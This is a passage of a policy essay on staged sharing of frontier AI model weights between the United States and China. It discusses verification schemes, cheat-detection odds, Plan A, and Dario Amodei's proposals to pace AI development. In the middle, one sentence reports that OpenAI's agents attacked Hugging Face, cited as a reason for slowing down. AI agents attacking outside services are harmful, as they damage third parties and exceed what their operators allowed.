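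The most ambitious published version is Plan A, which the research group AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In Gan's summary, the United States and China would declare their computing power, let inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and confine training to audited sites. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief news summary, gives one to two years for developing the verification technology. Other estimates are considerably longer.

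An 18-month wait is more than four times the rival's lag, but it would not make the offer obsolete, because the leader would choose which model to share at the end of the wait. In the meantime, however, the rival gets nothing and keeps racing, and the officials who wanted the deal may leave. The most dangerous models may also be developed before inspectors are in place.

How good the checks must be depends on their purpose. In Gan's example of an agreement to pause AI, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter one, because a cheat who is caught returns to the race and loses the gains from cooperation. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A leader that wants to learn whether a rival is trustworthy would need to catch far more cheats, eight out of nine in the earlier example. So equipment good enough for a pause may be too weak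 for weight transfer.

Engineers also have to choose whether chips should only report what they are doing or also block forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if one country has secretly found a way around the block, it may gain a longer head start because the other needs more time to unlock its own chips. Chips that only report make it easier to break an agreement suddenly, but they also let the other country resume the forbidden work more quickly.

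### Slowing development

If both countries halved their pace, the January model would stay ahead of the rival's best for eight months instead of four, and the weights would still have some value on 1 May. If only the leader slowed down, the rival would still match the January model in May and would catch up with the leader's newest model in about eight months.

That estimate is probably too short, because the rival depends partly on the leader's progress. In Gan's example, a rival six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from advances that spread from the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Gan got the percentage by fitting the model to assumed figures, not by measuring China's developers.

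Calls to slow AI development multiplied in 2026. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic links to the phrase "pacing the frontier". Plan A appeared the same month. Under it, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan is meant to stretch development that might otherwise take a single year to perhaps a decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers", and that people could enjoy the benefits of AI only by avoiding its risks.

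The proposal that drew answers from both governments came in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for it: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each AI company with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
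3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify one.

He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research. Anthropic adopted the first step on its own.

Amodei favours starting with narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself might follow. He also argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". Giving a rival frontier weights would shrink that lead, so his plan is hard to reconcile with the full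 sharing sequence. API access for a few medical laboratories might be compatible with his plan.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for American legislation in November, including speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. He still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted to keep the export controls while talking to China about safety.

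Other heads of American AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, backed the September essay, but President Trump did not. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. China's commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. That objection has some force, because a country that expects to negotiate from further behind in three years has good reason to race until then.

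The New Indian Express column adds a practical objection to Amodei's comparison of his speed limit to the Cold War agreements that capped missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The column also cites a preprint that models an AI race between two players. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the rival sprints to catch up. In the model, that situation ends if the rival comes to fear catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. If that holds for real governments, sharing incident reports and safety tests with Beijing could do more for a slowdown than another export rule.

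Even an agreed pause weakens with time. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret advance takes less time each year. In Gan's example, the agreement remains worth keeping for almost 19 months, or for nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start. By comparison, Plan A's pause would last five years. The payoffs in Gan's example are invented, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

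Gan's model also shows a conflict between pausing and sharing weights. The leader in that example needs at least 6.9 months between a rival's secret restart and the moment the rival catches up. With the same reliance on spreading advances, a four-month lag would at first give the leader about eight months, only about a month more than it needs. Sharing its best model's weights would eliminate that time. The agreement could then survive only if an equal rival still needed at least 6.9 months to build a decisive lead.

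### The designs compared

| Design | Result with a four-month lag and two-month steps | Main new risk | Published or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sequence | Weights arrive as the rival matches the model | – | Inferred |
| Rolling right to weights | Rival stays two months behind instead of four | A dangerous model falls due automatically | Inferred |
| Conditions written in advance | Saves four months of talks; the weights are still outdated | A hostile rival knows what to fake | Published for training limits and chips; inferred for models |
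| Several fields at once | Trust of up to 0.92 after two months, but 0.65 if half of hostile rivals are patient | A quarrel in one field spreads | Steps published; combination inferred |
| Stopping at hosting | Site stays four months ahead of the rival's own models | An attack on the site; the rival stays dependent | Inferred, from published ideas about shared access |
| Money, products or a say | The lag hardly matters | Money buys chips; payments may stop | Published, mainly for states away from the frontier |
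| Verification first | Offer starts a year or more later, with a current model | The delay outlasts the politics | Published |
| Both countries at half speed | Model stays ahead for eight months | A secret advance | Slowing published; use in staged sharing inferred |

Several of these designs work better together. The leader could open a provider-run site in a third country, keep its model up to date, and state in advance what would lead it to expand or close the site. Meanwhile, engineers from both countries could test ways of verifying larger commitments. In the common case, the antibiotic laboratory would have a current model from 1 March for as long as the arrangement lasted. The leader would not need trust of 0.9, because it would never hand over the weights. Beijing would have to accept a permanent service instead of a model of its own, and it might prefer to wait, since Chinese developers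 are only four months behind.
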